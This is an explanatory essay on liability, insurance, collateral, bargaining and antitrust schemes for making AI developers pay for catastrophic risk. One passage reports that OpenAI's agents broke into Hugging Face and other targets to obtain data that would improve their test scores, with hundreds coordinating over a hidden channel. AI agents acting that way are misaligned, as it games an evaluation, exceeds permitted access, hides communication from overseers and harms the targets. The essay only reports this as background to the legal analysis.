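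Weil calls his proposal a hybrid of liability and regulation, so the two approaches are closer than they appear. He wants legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance, since AI develops faster than courts decide cases. He would also require developers to be insured before they release dangerous systems, partly because some of them may underestimate the risk. The insurance requirement matters more for extinction risk, because it applies before release and doesn't depend on an accident happening first.

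### The law in late 2026

American courts could not easily adopt Weil's proposal under present law. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the victim's loss. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Weil thinks judges have the power to change these rules but probably won't, and that state legislatures are more likely to, although the US Constitution might still limit the size of awards.

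Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a smaller step, but Ramakrishnan expects the argument for it to weaken as more developers build dangerous models. This is because, under an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. Product liability, which covers defective goods, does not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not make developers strictly liable. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, which exposes companion chatbot companies to civil liability if they break the law's child-safety rules, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

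SB 813, which he had signed a day earlier, would originally have partly shielded developers from liability. The May 2025 version required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The signed law instead creates a system of state-approved auditors. Developers do not have to hire one, but an audit can help reduce their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

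BSA, a trade association of software companies, opposed the bill partly because it feared that courts would come to expect the voluntary audits. Courts could well do so under a negligence rule, since a jury may wonder why a careful developer did not have an audit. This expectation would be useful if the audits found real dangers. Under strict liability, an audit would help a developer only by preventing accidents.

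Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers for defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced another to protect developers from some claims when professionals use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work.

The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the producer was careless, but they will have to show that the product was defective. Companies cannot claim under the directive, and it does not provide punitive damages. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal that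 would have made carelessness by AI developers easier to prove in court.

### Who paid for the 2026 breaches?

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power for security research and to publish complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. In early August, Delangue told CNN that talks were going well. He added that a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish for a long legal fight with a leading AI developer, according to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

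Hugging Face might also have had trouble with an ordinary tort claim. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical model that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself. He says tort law currently offers no remedy for this, and that courts would have to create a new duty of care based on anti-hacking law. Hugging Face was in a similar position because it had to review more than 17,000 actions by the agents to contain the attack.

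On September 29, 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue AI systems, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also lists attacks on RubyGems and on Australian government websites. LASST was not a target, but it claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI says the case is without merit.

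Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". LASST wants a court order against further break-ins and asks for no damages. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, both are asking for a property rule, which would forbid the activity, rather than a liability rule, which would put a price on it.

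Weil's proposal would have given Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue, if it had a valid claim. Suppose it lost $10 million and a jury thought the test had carried a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, while punitive damages would be at least $3.4 billion, counting only American lives, and more if an accident had been unlikely. Lawyers would probably have taken such a case for a share of the award.

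The hard part of the trial would be estimating the risk. According to LASST's complaint, the agents broke in to get data that would help them score better on the test. OpenAI's experts could argue that such a narrow goal would never have led to a wider disaster. Opposing experts could point out that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

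## Insurance, posted collateral and state cover

A firm that could never pay a trillion-dollar damages award can still pay an annual insurance premium. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance so that victims receive something even if the driver has little money. A government could likewise require a developer to buy cover for the harm a frontier model might do before training or releasing it.

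Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion, and a better-isolated test system would halve that chance for $40 million. A developer with only $5 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so the system would reduce its expected loss from $50 million to $25 million. That saving is less than the system's price, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the law requires the developer to insure the full $10 billion, a premium that just covers the expected loss is $100 million without the system and $50 million with it, so buying the system now saves the developer $10 million overall.

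Insurance encourages developers to take care only if the insurer can see what precautions they take. If it can't, it charges careful and careless developers the same, and an insured developer has less reason to take care because someone else pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspecting the customer's work, charging more for risky conduct and refusing to cover the riskiest customers. They sometimes also lobby for stricter rules, as American car insurers did for airbags.

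Insurers would not take this trouble over extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim and could sell the cover for almost nothing. Private insurers can therefore price only the risk of disasters that leave someone alive to make a claim.

### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six conditions that a risk should meet before an insurer will take it on, condensed from a list Berliner published in 1982. The table applies these conditions to a catastrophe caused by AI, but the verdicts in it don't come from the paper.

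| Condition | Does an AI catastrophe meet it? |
|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Mostly, unless somebody uses the model to do harm on purpose |
| The insurer can estimate how likely and how large the loss is | No, because there are no past cases to count |
| Customers' losses are independent of one another | No, because many firms rely on the same few models |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Only if the policy sets one, far below the full harm |
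| Both sides can accept the premium | Only for a small part of the loss |
| The customer does not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless once insured | Doubtful, because the developer chooses how fast to go and knows most about the danger |

The third condition matters even for moderate accidents. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never pay more than twenty. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and would fail together, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Leung and colleagues regard this dependence on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies'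 models underlie more than 80% of business uses.

### What insurers offer in 2026

Most insurance against AI accidents is unintended. Insurers wrote general liability, cyber and professional policies without AI in mind, but a court might find that they cover AI accidents anyway. The industry calls this silent cover. Some insurers have begun to replace it with policies that name particular AI risks. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers are specialising. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered models that lose accuracy as the world changes. Armilla's policies emphasise answers that models make up, and Coalition covers the response to deepfakes.

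Other insurers are removing cover for AI from their older policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on what companies say publicly, so customers may have less cover than the product pages suggest.

Insurance for AI catastrophes hardly exists. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects nearly all existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. After talking to insurers, he thinks a few might offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects no offers much above $500 million.

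As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues thought that businesses using AI agents could have billions of dollars of cover by 2030. For that, insurers would have to model failures that hit many customers at once, share data on accidents and agree on safety standards. Insurers usually sell small policies at first and raise the limits as claims come in, but AI changes too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. For biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues call for other institutions, such as an insurer owned by the developers and a government backstop.

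The report also warns that insurers could suddenly stop covering AI. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the loss of terrorism cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. If insurers withdrew from AI in the same way, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars.

### When insurance makes customers safer

In a 2025 article, Cristian Trout examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, and the evidence he collects is mixed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article.

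American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. In one study of American drivers, those who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance also appears to reduce oil spills and leaks from waste tanks. But it sometimes increases small, frequent pollution, and some insurers protect their customers from lawsuits without reducing harm. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them to avoid being sued, and some cyber insurers hire lawyers who conceal damaging evidence.

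From cases like these, Trout works out what makes insurers useful as regulators:

- Liability should be clear and strict. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry may want its accepted standard of care to stay low, because customers who meet the standard owe nothing.
- The customers should be few and large, so that inspecting each one is worth the cost, and the policies should be big enough that a single disaster would hurt the insurer.
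- The insurer should specialise in the industry. Nearly all the best examples are mutuals, which their customers own.
- One insurer is often better than several, because a competitor can copy its safety research or lure away the customers it has made safer.
- The danger should fall mainly on outsiders, since customers already punish a firm for products that hurt them.

Catastrophic AI risk could meet most of these conditions, but Trout doubts that developers would buy the cover voluntarily. He wants a law requiring only the few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes for at least $2 billion. It would bar captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because the largest technology firms would otherwise insure themselves and nobody new would inspect them. If ordinary insurers refused to take part, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual. It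 would also threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the developers did not form one.

A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial reason to prevent its rivals' accidents, because all members would share the cost of claims. This incentive would not extend to losses above the policy limit. Members might also agree on lax inspections, which would save them money until an accident occurred.

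The price of such insurance would do little to stop the example run. At 10% of the maximum payout, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million, which a firm hoping to gain $10 billion would readily pay. The run's expected cost to Americans is 1,700 times that premium. Any benefit would have to come from the insurer's power to inspect the run and refuse to cover it. Trout argues that precautions against survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction. That is plausible for precautions against a model escaping from a test, but much less so for precautions against a model giving patients the wrong dose.

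### Could the developers pay $20 billion?

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that firms cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Trout tests this argument with a bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that any company can insure commercially. By his figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, so the bill would not have bankrupted them. It probably would have bankrupted smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they were losing money and would have had to persuade investors to pay.

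Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and its valuation has since risen well above that, so a $20 billion bill is now less likely to ruin it. But a valuation isn't cash, and Trout warned that investors might respond by trying to sell their shares instead of putting in more money.

Trout concluded that developers' inability to pay damages is not the main problem, though he had expected it to be. He puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' optimism and the fact that rivals share the benefits of safety research. He suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

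His conclusion holds only for losses that insurers could cover. Even the largest developers remain judgment-proof against damage in the trillions.

### Layers of cover and the nuclear example

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers would not cover a plant. The US Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of an accident into layers. Today the owner of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. The federal government originally promised $500 million above the private layer, but the industry's shared fund later replaced that commitment.

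A similar scheme for frontier AI might look like this, with boundaries chosen only for illustration:

| Part of the loss | Who pays | What makes developers careful |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | Private insurers or a mutual | Premiums, inspections and the threat of losing cover |
| $2 billion to $20 billion | All frontier developers together | Pressure from rivals who would share the bill |
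| $20 billion to $1 trillion | The government | A fee, if it rises with the risk |
| Above $1 trillion | Nobody | Nothing, unless the fee covers this part too |

The shared layer of cover would be harder to fund for AI than for nuclear power. The nuclear fund draws on more than 90 reactors, while five AI developers sharing $18 billion would owe $3.6 billion each. They might also have to pay just when the accident had scared away their customers.

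A limit on liability also works as a subsidy, because firms keep the profit from taking risks but don't pay for harm above the limit. Even without a legal limit, developers may expect the government to rescue them or pay for the emergency response. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and lists it among the reasons a firm might take too little care.

### The state as insurer of last resort

If the government is going to bear the largest losses anyway, it could charge for doing so. Trout suggests that it act openly as insurer of last resort, charge developers premiums based on the risk they pose, and spend the money on safety and on managing the disruption AI causes. He writes that for extinction, the premium is "effectively a Pigouvian tax".

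State cover is real insurance for survivable disasters, but not for extinction. Suppose the example run also has a 1% chance of causing a survivable disaster that costs $100 billion. The private and shared layers pay the first $20 billion, so the government faces a 1% chance of paying $80 billion and should charge $800 million. The victims would be compensated, which a tax does not guarantee. The charge for the risk of extinction would be $340 billion, the same as under the tax, and no victims would survive to claim compensation.

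Calling the whole charge insurance could therefore lead a government to set it too low. If the government charged what it expected to pay out, as an insurer would, the charge would be $800 million and the firm would go ahead with the run. To prevent the run, the government has to charge for a loss that will never appear in its accounts.

Officials would also have to set the fee. For survivable disasters, they could look at what private insurers charge, since insurers lose their own money if they guess badly. Trout finds that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, as with nuclear accidents, but that terrorism in 2001 and the Covid-19 lockdowns caught them unprepared. Extinction risk would have no market price to copy. If officials assumed that it was a fixed fraction of the chance of an insurable accident, a developer could cut its fee by preventing only the ordinary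 accidents. Officials would therefore need their own estimate of extinction risk, as they would for a tax.

A flat fee would avoid the estimate but lose most of the benefit. The United States pays for some oil-spill damage from a fund that charges the industry a fixed amount per barrel, regardless of a company's safety record. Trout considers this the worst form of insurance for encouraging care and thinks it is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

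### Collateral posted in advance

A government could also require a developer to set money aside before deployment and forfeit it if the developer broke the rules. Tan proposes two ways to do this, escrow and a modified catastrophe bond. In escrow, an independent custodian holds the money. A catastrophe bond normally raises money from investors, who lose it if a specified disaster happens, but in Tan's version the developer puts up the money and a legally separate company holds it. The developer forfeits the money if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows.

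Tan adds this collateral, C, to his model of two players racing to deploy AGI. As before, V is the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss each player suffers if it is not, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs become

leader = πV − (1−π)(D + C) − I

follower = −(1−π)D

The shared loss still cancels when a player compares the two roles, but the collateral does not, because only the leader can lose it. Leading is now better than following only if V is above

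[I + (1−π)C] / π

Tan's social planner, who counts both players' losses, would wait until V reached

[I + 2(1−π)D] / π

The two thresholds are equal when C = 2D. The collateral has to be twice the shared loss because the leader must act as if it bore the loss of both players. With the figures used earlier (a 90% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 1 and a loss of 100 for each player), the threshold rises as follows:

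| Collateral | Lowest value of AGI at which a player races to deploy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 23.3, the planner's threshold |

The formula does not quite match the rule Tan describes. In the formula, the leader loses the collateral only if its AGI proves unsafe, a 10% chance, whereas in the rule a leader without a certificate loses it for certain. Under the rule, collateral of 20 would deter the leader as much as 200 does in the table. In general, the required amount falls from 2D to 2(1−π)D, the two players' combined expected loss.

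Tan admits that nobody could post 2D if D were the cost of global ruin, since the sum would exceed the resources of any company or state. He still favours partial collateral, because every increase raises the threshold and because 2D could be a workable target for survivable disasters. He adds that a developer can't know in advance whether an unsafe system would cause a survivable disaster or a fatal one, so a rule that discourages survivable disasters also discourages fatal ones.

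A better argument for partial collateral is that it only has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the firm planning the example run posts $20 billion. If it would lose the money only in the event of extinction, its expected cost is $2 million, which is too little to change its decision. If it would lose the money for going ahead without a certificate, it won't go ahead without one, because it hopes to gain only $10 billion. So Trout may be right that cash forfeited only after a rare accident would hardly affect the leading developers, but the same cash could make them obey a safety rule.

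Collateral of this kind enforces an approval system but does not charge the firm for the remaining risk. Once certified, the firm gets the $20 billion back and pays nothing for any danger the certifier missed or accepted. Collateral also works less well on a developer that expects to dominate the world by being first. Tan accepts that such a developer might willingly lose the collateral to win, so he also proposes that the winner share the prize.

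### Apocalypse insurance

AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed a more radical scheme in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). A developer would pay, in advance, everyone whose life it would put at risk. For the example run, each American would receive $1,000. The total would be $340 billion, the same as the tax, but it would go to the people in danger instead of the treasury.

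Soares argues that libertarians should welcome this scheme. A free market depends on people not taking one another's property, and he considers it a kind of theft to gamble with other people's lives, keep the winnings and leave them with the losses. If a project is worth the risk, the developer can share enough of the gain to leave everyone better off. He would let developers borrow against their future profits to pay, but part of those profits might have come anyway from a safer rival a little later, and he thinks the developer shouldn't be able to pledge that part. He does not expect any country to adopt the scheme, and in practice he supports a government-enforced worldwide halt to AI development.

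In the LessWrong comments on *Apocalypse insurance*, one reader asked who would jail researchers who refused to buy the insurance, and suspected that the enforcer would amount to a state. Another pointed out that the scheme charges people for harm they have not yet done, so whoever estimates the harm could use that power against activities that ought to be free. A third argued that actuaries cannot assess the risk, and that a made-up premium with a low ceiling might only make a reckless project look acceptable.

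The third objection applies to ordinary insurance but misses part of Soares's idea. An insurer needs a record of past losses because it has to pay future claims, while Soares's developer pays at the start and owes nothing later. The developer needs a price that people will accept for the risk. They can't judge an offer of $1,000 without some idea of whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, so the scheme still depends on an estimate that both sides trust. The objection about official power is harder to answer. One commenter thought that respected courts could separate real harms from invented ones, as they do in other disputes, but that would be much easier with lead dust than with an extinction risk on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

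## Bargaining between developers and the people at risk

Soares's scheme needs an official estimate of the risk to set the price. Under Coase's approach, the developer and the public would negotiate the price themselves, starting from the rights the law gave them. If the law let developers impose the risk, the public would have to pay them to stop, but if it gave the public a right to be free of the risk, developers would have to buy permission. In practice developers hold the right, because American and European law lets them train a new model without the consent of the people it might harm.

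### One run, two starting points

Suppose the example run is worth $50 billion to the firm, five times the gain assumed so far, and each American would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it, or $340 billion in total. If the firm has the right to proceed, any payment between $50 billion and $340 billion to cancel the run leaves both sides better off, and the cheapest deal costs each American about $147. If the public has the right to block the run, the firm can offer each person at most $147 to accept a risk they would pay $1,000 to avoid, so they refuse. The run does not happen under either rule.

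Bargaining might lead to a safer version of the run. Suppose the firm could cut the risk to 1 in a million for another $5 billion. If the firm holds the right, the public pays it a little over $5 billion, or about $15 each, to make the change. People won't pay another $45 billion to cancel the safer run, because removing the remaining risk is worth only $10 to each person, or $3.4 billion in total. If the public holds the right, the firm buys everyone's permission for that $3.4 billion and keeps more than $41 billion. With costless bargaining, the run becomes safer whoever starts with the right.

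### Why nobody makes the deal

The most obvious obstacle is that all 8.2 billion people are parties to the bargain. At the income-adjusted value of a life used earlier, permission for the safer version would cost the firm about $1.70 per person, or $14 billion in total, which it could afford. But the deal fails if finding people, explaining the risk and collecting their signatures costs more than about $3.80 per person. Mailing everyone a letter and a reply envelope could use up most of that.

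If the public has to pay the firm, people will free-ride. An American who keeps her $147 reduces a $50 billion fund by about three parts in a billion and enjoys the same protection. Fundraisers sometimes ask for pledges that are due only if the total reaches a target. No one then pays into a fund that falls short, but each person would still prefer that others pledge instead. A government could collect the money through taxes, but a government with that power could also tax or forbid the run, which would be cheaper for the public.

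When the firm has to pay the public, hold-outs can block the deal. After paying every American $10, the firm would have a little over $41 billion left from the safer version. If one American in 100,000 refused to sign for less than $15 million, those 3,400 people would demand a total of $51 billion, and the deal would fail.

Future people can't sign an agreement. At a discount rate of 1%, counting them raised the example run's cost to Americans from $340 billion to $1.0 trillion. A firm that expected to gain $500 billion could pay every living American to consent to a run that costs more than it is worth once future people are counted. Parents might ask for more on their children's behalf, but they have less reason to bargain for people born in 2200.

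Making the public pay also rewards threats. Once a government has paid $50 billion to stop one training run, any firm with enough chips can announce another. The firm need not want to carry it out, and it loses nothing by giving up a run that would have earned nothing. The government would also have to pay every capable lab, since one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule in Gan's model. Giving the right to the public removes the reward for threats, as long as the state enforces it.

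Disagreement about the risk matters more when the firm has to buy the public's permission than when the public has to pay the firm to stop. A firm that thinks its run is harmless will still give up a $50 billion gain if the public pays it $60 billion. But a firm buying permission has to satisfy the most worried people. Suppose 99% of Americans think the run is harmless and 1% think its risk is 1 in 100. The worried people want $100,000 each, or $340 billion in total, which the firm can't pay.

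The starting right also changes what a developer wants people to believe. A developer that needs permission gains by making its model look safe, while one that hopes to be paid not to proceed gains by making it look dangerous. Either way, people would have reason to distrust what the developer says about the risk.

Finally, nobody could enforce the contract after an existential catastrophe. If the public paid a firm not to proceed and it secretly went ahead, a court could punish the firm only if humanity survived and somebody found out. The public would therefore need inspectors and would be wise to pay in instalments. A firm buying permission to proceed would have to pay in advance, as in Soares's scheme, because people killed by the training run could not collect a share of later profits.

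### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to bear it

Even if bargaining cost nothing, whether a dangerous project went ahead could depend on who held the legal right at the start. A person's willingness to pay is the most she would give up to avoid a risk, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to bear it. The two should be nearly equal for a tiny risk, but they can differ greatly for a large one, because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for.

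On Jones's figures, an American's life is worth $10 million, about six times what she will consume in the rest of her life, so her remaining consumption is about $1.7 million. Suppose γ is 2, so that extra consumption loses its value quickly. Her wellbeing is then 7 − 1/c, where c is her consumption relative to today's and death counts as zero. It is 6 now and can never reach 7, however rich she becomes.

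To avoid a chance p of dying, she will pay until the certain but poorer life is no better than the gamble. To bear the risk, she must receive enough for the gamble to match the life she has now. As shares of her remaining consumption, the two amounts are

willingness to pay = 6p / (1 + 6p)

willingness to accept = 6p / (1 − 7p)

| Chance of death | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would accept to bear it |
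|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $94,000 | $108,000 |
| 10% | $625,000 | $3.3 million |
| 15% | $790,000 | No amount is enough |

Above a risk of one in seven, no payment can compensate her, because money can raise her wellbeing by at most a sixth.

Now suppose the labs' plans together carry a 10% risk of extinction and would earn them $1 million for every American, equal in total to nearly twelve years of American GDP. Neither side can then buy the right from the other. If the labs hold the right, people can offer them at most $625,000 each, so the labs refuse and go ahead. If the public holds it, people want $3.3 million each and the labs can pay them only $1 million each, so development stops.

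This calculation makes almost no difference to the example run, but the endowment effect might matter. Krier discusses this effect in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. It is people's tendency to demand far more for giving up a right than they would have paid to get it. Suppose people would each pay $1,000 to avoid the example run but would want $5,000 to accept it. A run worth $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American, would then go ahead only if the firm started with the right.

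Wealth also affects the bargain, as it did with the right to clean air. In a worldwide sale, the average person would accept about $170 to allow the example run, and the poorest people would accept much less for giving up the same chance of survival. Krier calls the choice of who starts with a right "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

### Sharing the prize

Labs could bargain with one another much more easily than with the public, because there are only a few of them. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI because the winner takes everything, so they could slow down by agreeing in advance to share the prize. If the follower gets a share S, a player races to deploy once the value of AGI passes

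I / [(1 − 2S)π]

As before, I is the cost of deployment and π the chance that the AGI is safe. The share counts twice because it makes winning less attractive and losing more attractive. With D as each player's loss in a disaster, the players wait as long as would be best for the two of them together when the share is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

With the figures used earlier (a 90% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 1 and a loss of 100 for each player), S* is 47.6%.

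| Follower's share of the prize | Lowest value of AGI at which a player races to deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 47.6% | 23.3, best for the two players together |
| 50% | No value is high enough |

Giving away a modest share of the prize does little, since a quarter only doubles the value AGI must reach before the two players race. Close to an equal split, small mistakes in the share have large effects. If the public would lose 50 times as much as the two players combined, the right share would be about 49.95%, and the players should wait until AGI was worth about 1,100. A share of 49% would let them race at 56. Tan would err on the side of a larger share because a disaster could be permanent while delay only postpones benefits, though people who die waiting for a treatment would never receive those benefits.

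Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, in which developers agree in advance to share the winner's profits from AGI. He takes the idea from a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. If the money went to the public instead of the rival, the clause would slow the race less, because the loser would still get nothing. In the example, the winner would wait equally long whether it had promised 47.6% of the prize to its rival or 95% to the public. Unless it gave away nearly the whole prize, a clause that compensated the people at risk would therefore be a poor way to stop the race.

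A promise to share the prize would also be hard to enforce. Tan assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. Krier describes the same problem in politics, crediting the idea to Daron Acemoglu. Rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no outside authority can hold them to it. The promise is more believable if the prize is ordinary profit and the winner still has to obey the courts.

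The labs would also need to monitor one another. Tan expects reliable inspection to calm the race while both players are far from AGI. Near the end, inspection could instead set off a sprint, because a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. Sharing the prize would weaken the motive for that sprint.

A merger would go further and combine the whole prize. The merged firm would count losses to both sets of shareholders, but still not losses to the public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a milder version from OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. This would end a dangerous race if OpenAI kept the promise. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and a lab that thinks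 it is safer than its rivals may never decide that one does.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Felstead lists other ways for labs to cooperate, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work and pausing together when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, including those that restrict output, fix prices or divide up customers. He argues that fear of a lawsuit may prevent useful, legal cooperation. He wants Congress or the regulators to say clearly what labs may do, using the existing rules for joint research and information sharing as a model.

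Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to joint testing than to agreements on the pace of development. A 2014 US government policy already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that policy could serve as a model for sharing information about AI dangers, but it does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow down could count as a restriction on output and that existing exemptions would only partly protect it.

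Such agreements deserve suspicion because they can also weaken competition. Suppose three firms agree to skip the example run, which spares their shareholders an expected loss of $300 million. If weaker competition also lets them charge customers an extra $5 billion, safety is a small part of their reason to sign. The public could still gain far more than it loses, because Americans would avoid a risk valued at $340 billion. But the firms would also have a reason to hold back harmless products. An exemption should therefore cover only agreements to skip dangerous training and leave the firms to compete over prices, customers and safe products.

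AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly objects that small newcomers could not afford the rules that established labs propose. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

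Other officials think labs can already cooperate on safety. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption. Neither man promised that the government would tolerate an agreement on the pace of development.

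Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the government decides. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Customers who want faster progress can therefore challenge a slowdown in court, but people who fear the risk have no matching right to demand one.

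### The letter, the essay and the Accord

The companies' public commitments in 2026 give some idea of what labs will agree to. "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI staff mentioned earlier, appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and the number of signatures soon rose. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

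Nobody who signed the letter promised to slow down, so it contains nothing to enforce. But it requests tools meant to provide "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). These would be useful for a later bargain, because labs can't trade promises about speed until they can check whether the others have slowed. The letter mentions society's interest, but its signatories all worked for the labs.

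Amodei went further in his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that labs let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving evaluators the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from release. Holding back releases alone would not remove the danger from training.

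No lab promised to slow down in return for the same promise from a rival. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits.

Reputation is the main thing holding the labs to their promise about evaluators. It may have some influence, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said investors were being asked to pay for safety credibility. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have since given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei wrote in the essay Zvi discusses that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

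Outside evaluators don't represent the public either. They can report a danger, but they can't refuse a training run on behalf of the people it endangers. They may also depend on the lab for money. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which would give Accenture a reason to keep its client happy.

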